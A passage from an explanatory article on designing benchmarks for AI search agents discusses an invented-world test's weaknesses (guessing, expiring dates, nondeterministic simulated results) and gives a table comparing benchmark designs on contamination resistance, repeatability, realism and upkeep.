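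The evidence about learning is weaker. In GPT-5's longer searches, about 32% of first queries found a fact, but after several searches the overall success rate fell to between 22% and 24%. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent didn't improve its queries. But agents probably find the easiest facts first, so the success rate could fall even if the queries were improving.

The test also measures how quickly an agent works out the rules of an unusual search engine. Advice on how to write queries raised Tongyi DeepResearch's score by 12 points and Qwen3-32B's by 9. On the real web, a broad query often works well because someone may have already written an article that answers it, such as a comparison of two clubs. The invented world also has no full pages to open and no sources that contradict the facts. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 63.1% on BrowseComp-Plus with its original search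 software but 7.4% on this test, so a low score here doesn't mean that an agent is bad at searching elsewhere.

### Guesses and expiry dates in an invented world

Models can still guess some answers when the facts are invented. The small model Youtu Agent 7B almost never searched when it received advice, but still got 4% to 5% of the questions right. GPT-5 found only 19% of the facts but got 33% of the questions right. Some questions probably need only a few of the facts, and others are easy to guess. For example, picking one of the two clubs in the question about United and Dortmund gives about an even chance of being right. A closed-book run of GPT-5 would show how much guessing contributes to its score.

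The researchers have published the questions and facts, so developers could train models on them. The invented events will also conflict with real ones once their dates pass. The 2026/27 season is already under way, and Ethan Graham's invented transfer is dated January 10, 2027. A model trained in 2028 may know that no such transfer happened and distrust the search results. The researchers can avoid this by writing new questions with later dates, but they would then need overlap runs to compare the new scores with the old ones.

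The same agent could also get different search results on different runs, because Qwen3-235B writes them each time. The model might also accept a query as narrow enough to answer on one run and reject it on the next. Testers could send it a few hundred saved queries several times and count how often it returns the same fact. But Qwen3-235B's weights are public, so testers can keep using exactly the same model, which isn't possible with a commercial search engine.

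### Which design for which purpose?

The table compares these designs with those in earlier sections. The ratings are rough judgements about a newly released test. Repeatability means how closely a tester could reproduce an agent's score a year later, assuming the agent is still available.

| Design | Resistance to memory | Resistance to search leakage | Repeatability | Realism | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
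| Fixed questions on the live web (BrowseComp) | Low | Low, as copies spread | Medium: the questions stay the same but the web changes | Medium: real web, contrived questions | Low |
| Recent facts, questions written by people (LiveBrowseComp) | High for some months | Medium: copies can appear after release | Medium for one set; low between sets without overlap runs | Medium | High: people write and check each set |
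| Recent facts, questions written by models (LiveNewsBench, EvoBrowseComp) | High for some months | Medium | Medium for one set; low between sets without overlap runs | Medium | Medium: computing costs and human checks |
| Answers computed at test time (RT-QA) | High if answers change fast | High for copied answers, low for published programs | Low: answers and pages change daily | High | Medium: programs need repairs |
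| Rubrics that check cited pages (Mind2Web 2) | Medium to high, depending on the task | Medium: the grading programs are public | Low for new runs; high for regrading saved answers | High | High: long rubrics and saved pages |
| Future events (FutureX, ForecastBench) | Very high until the outcome is known | High for outcomes, low for other people's forecasts | Very low: the moment has passed | High for forecasting | High: constant new questions, and a wait for results |
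| Stored document collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | Low | High against new leaks | High | Low to medium, depending on the collection | Very low |
| Dated copies of the web (Time Machine) | Depends on the questions and the model's cutoff | Fairly high, but not complete | Fairly high for up to a year | Medium to high | Low for testers, high for the search company |
| Invented world (the parallel-world test) | High until developers train on it | High | Fairly high, if the model that writes the search results is consistent | Low | Low at first; the dates eventually expire |
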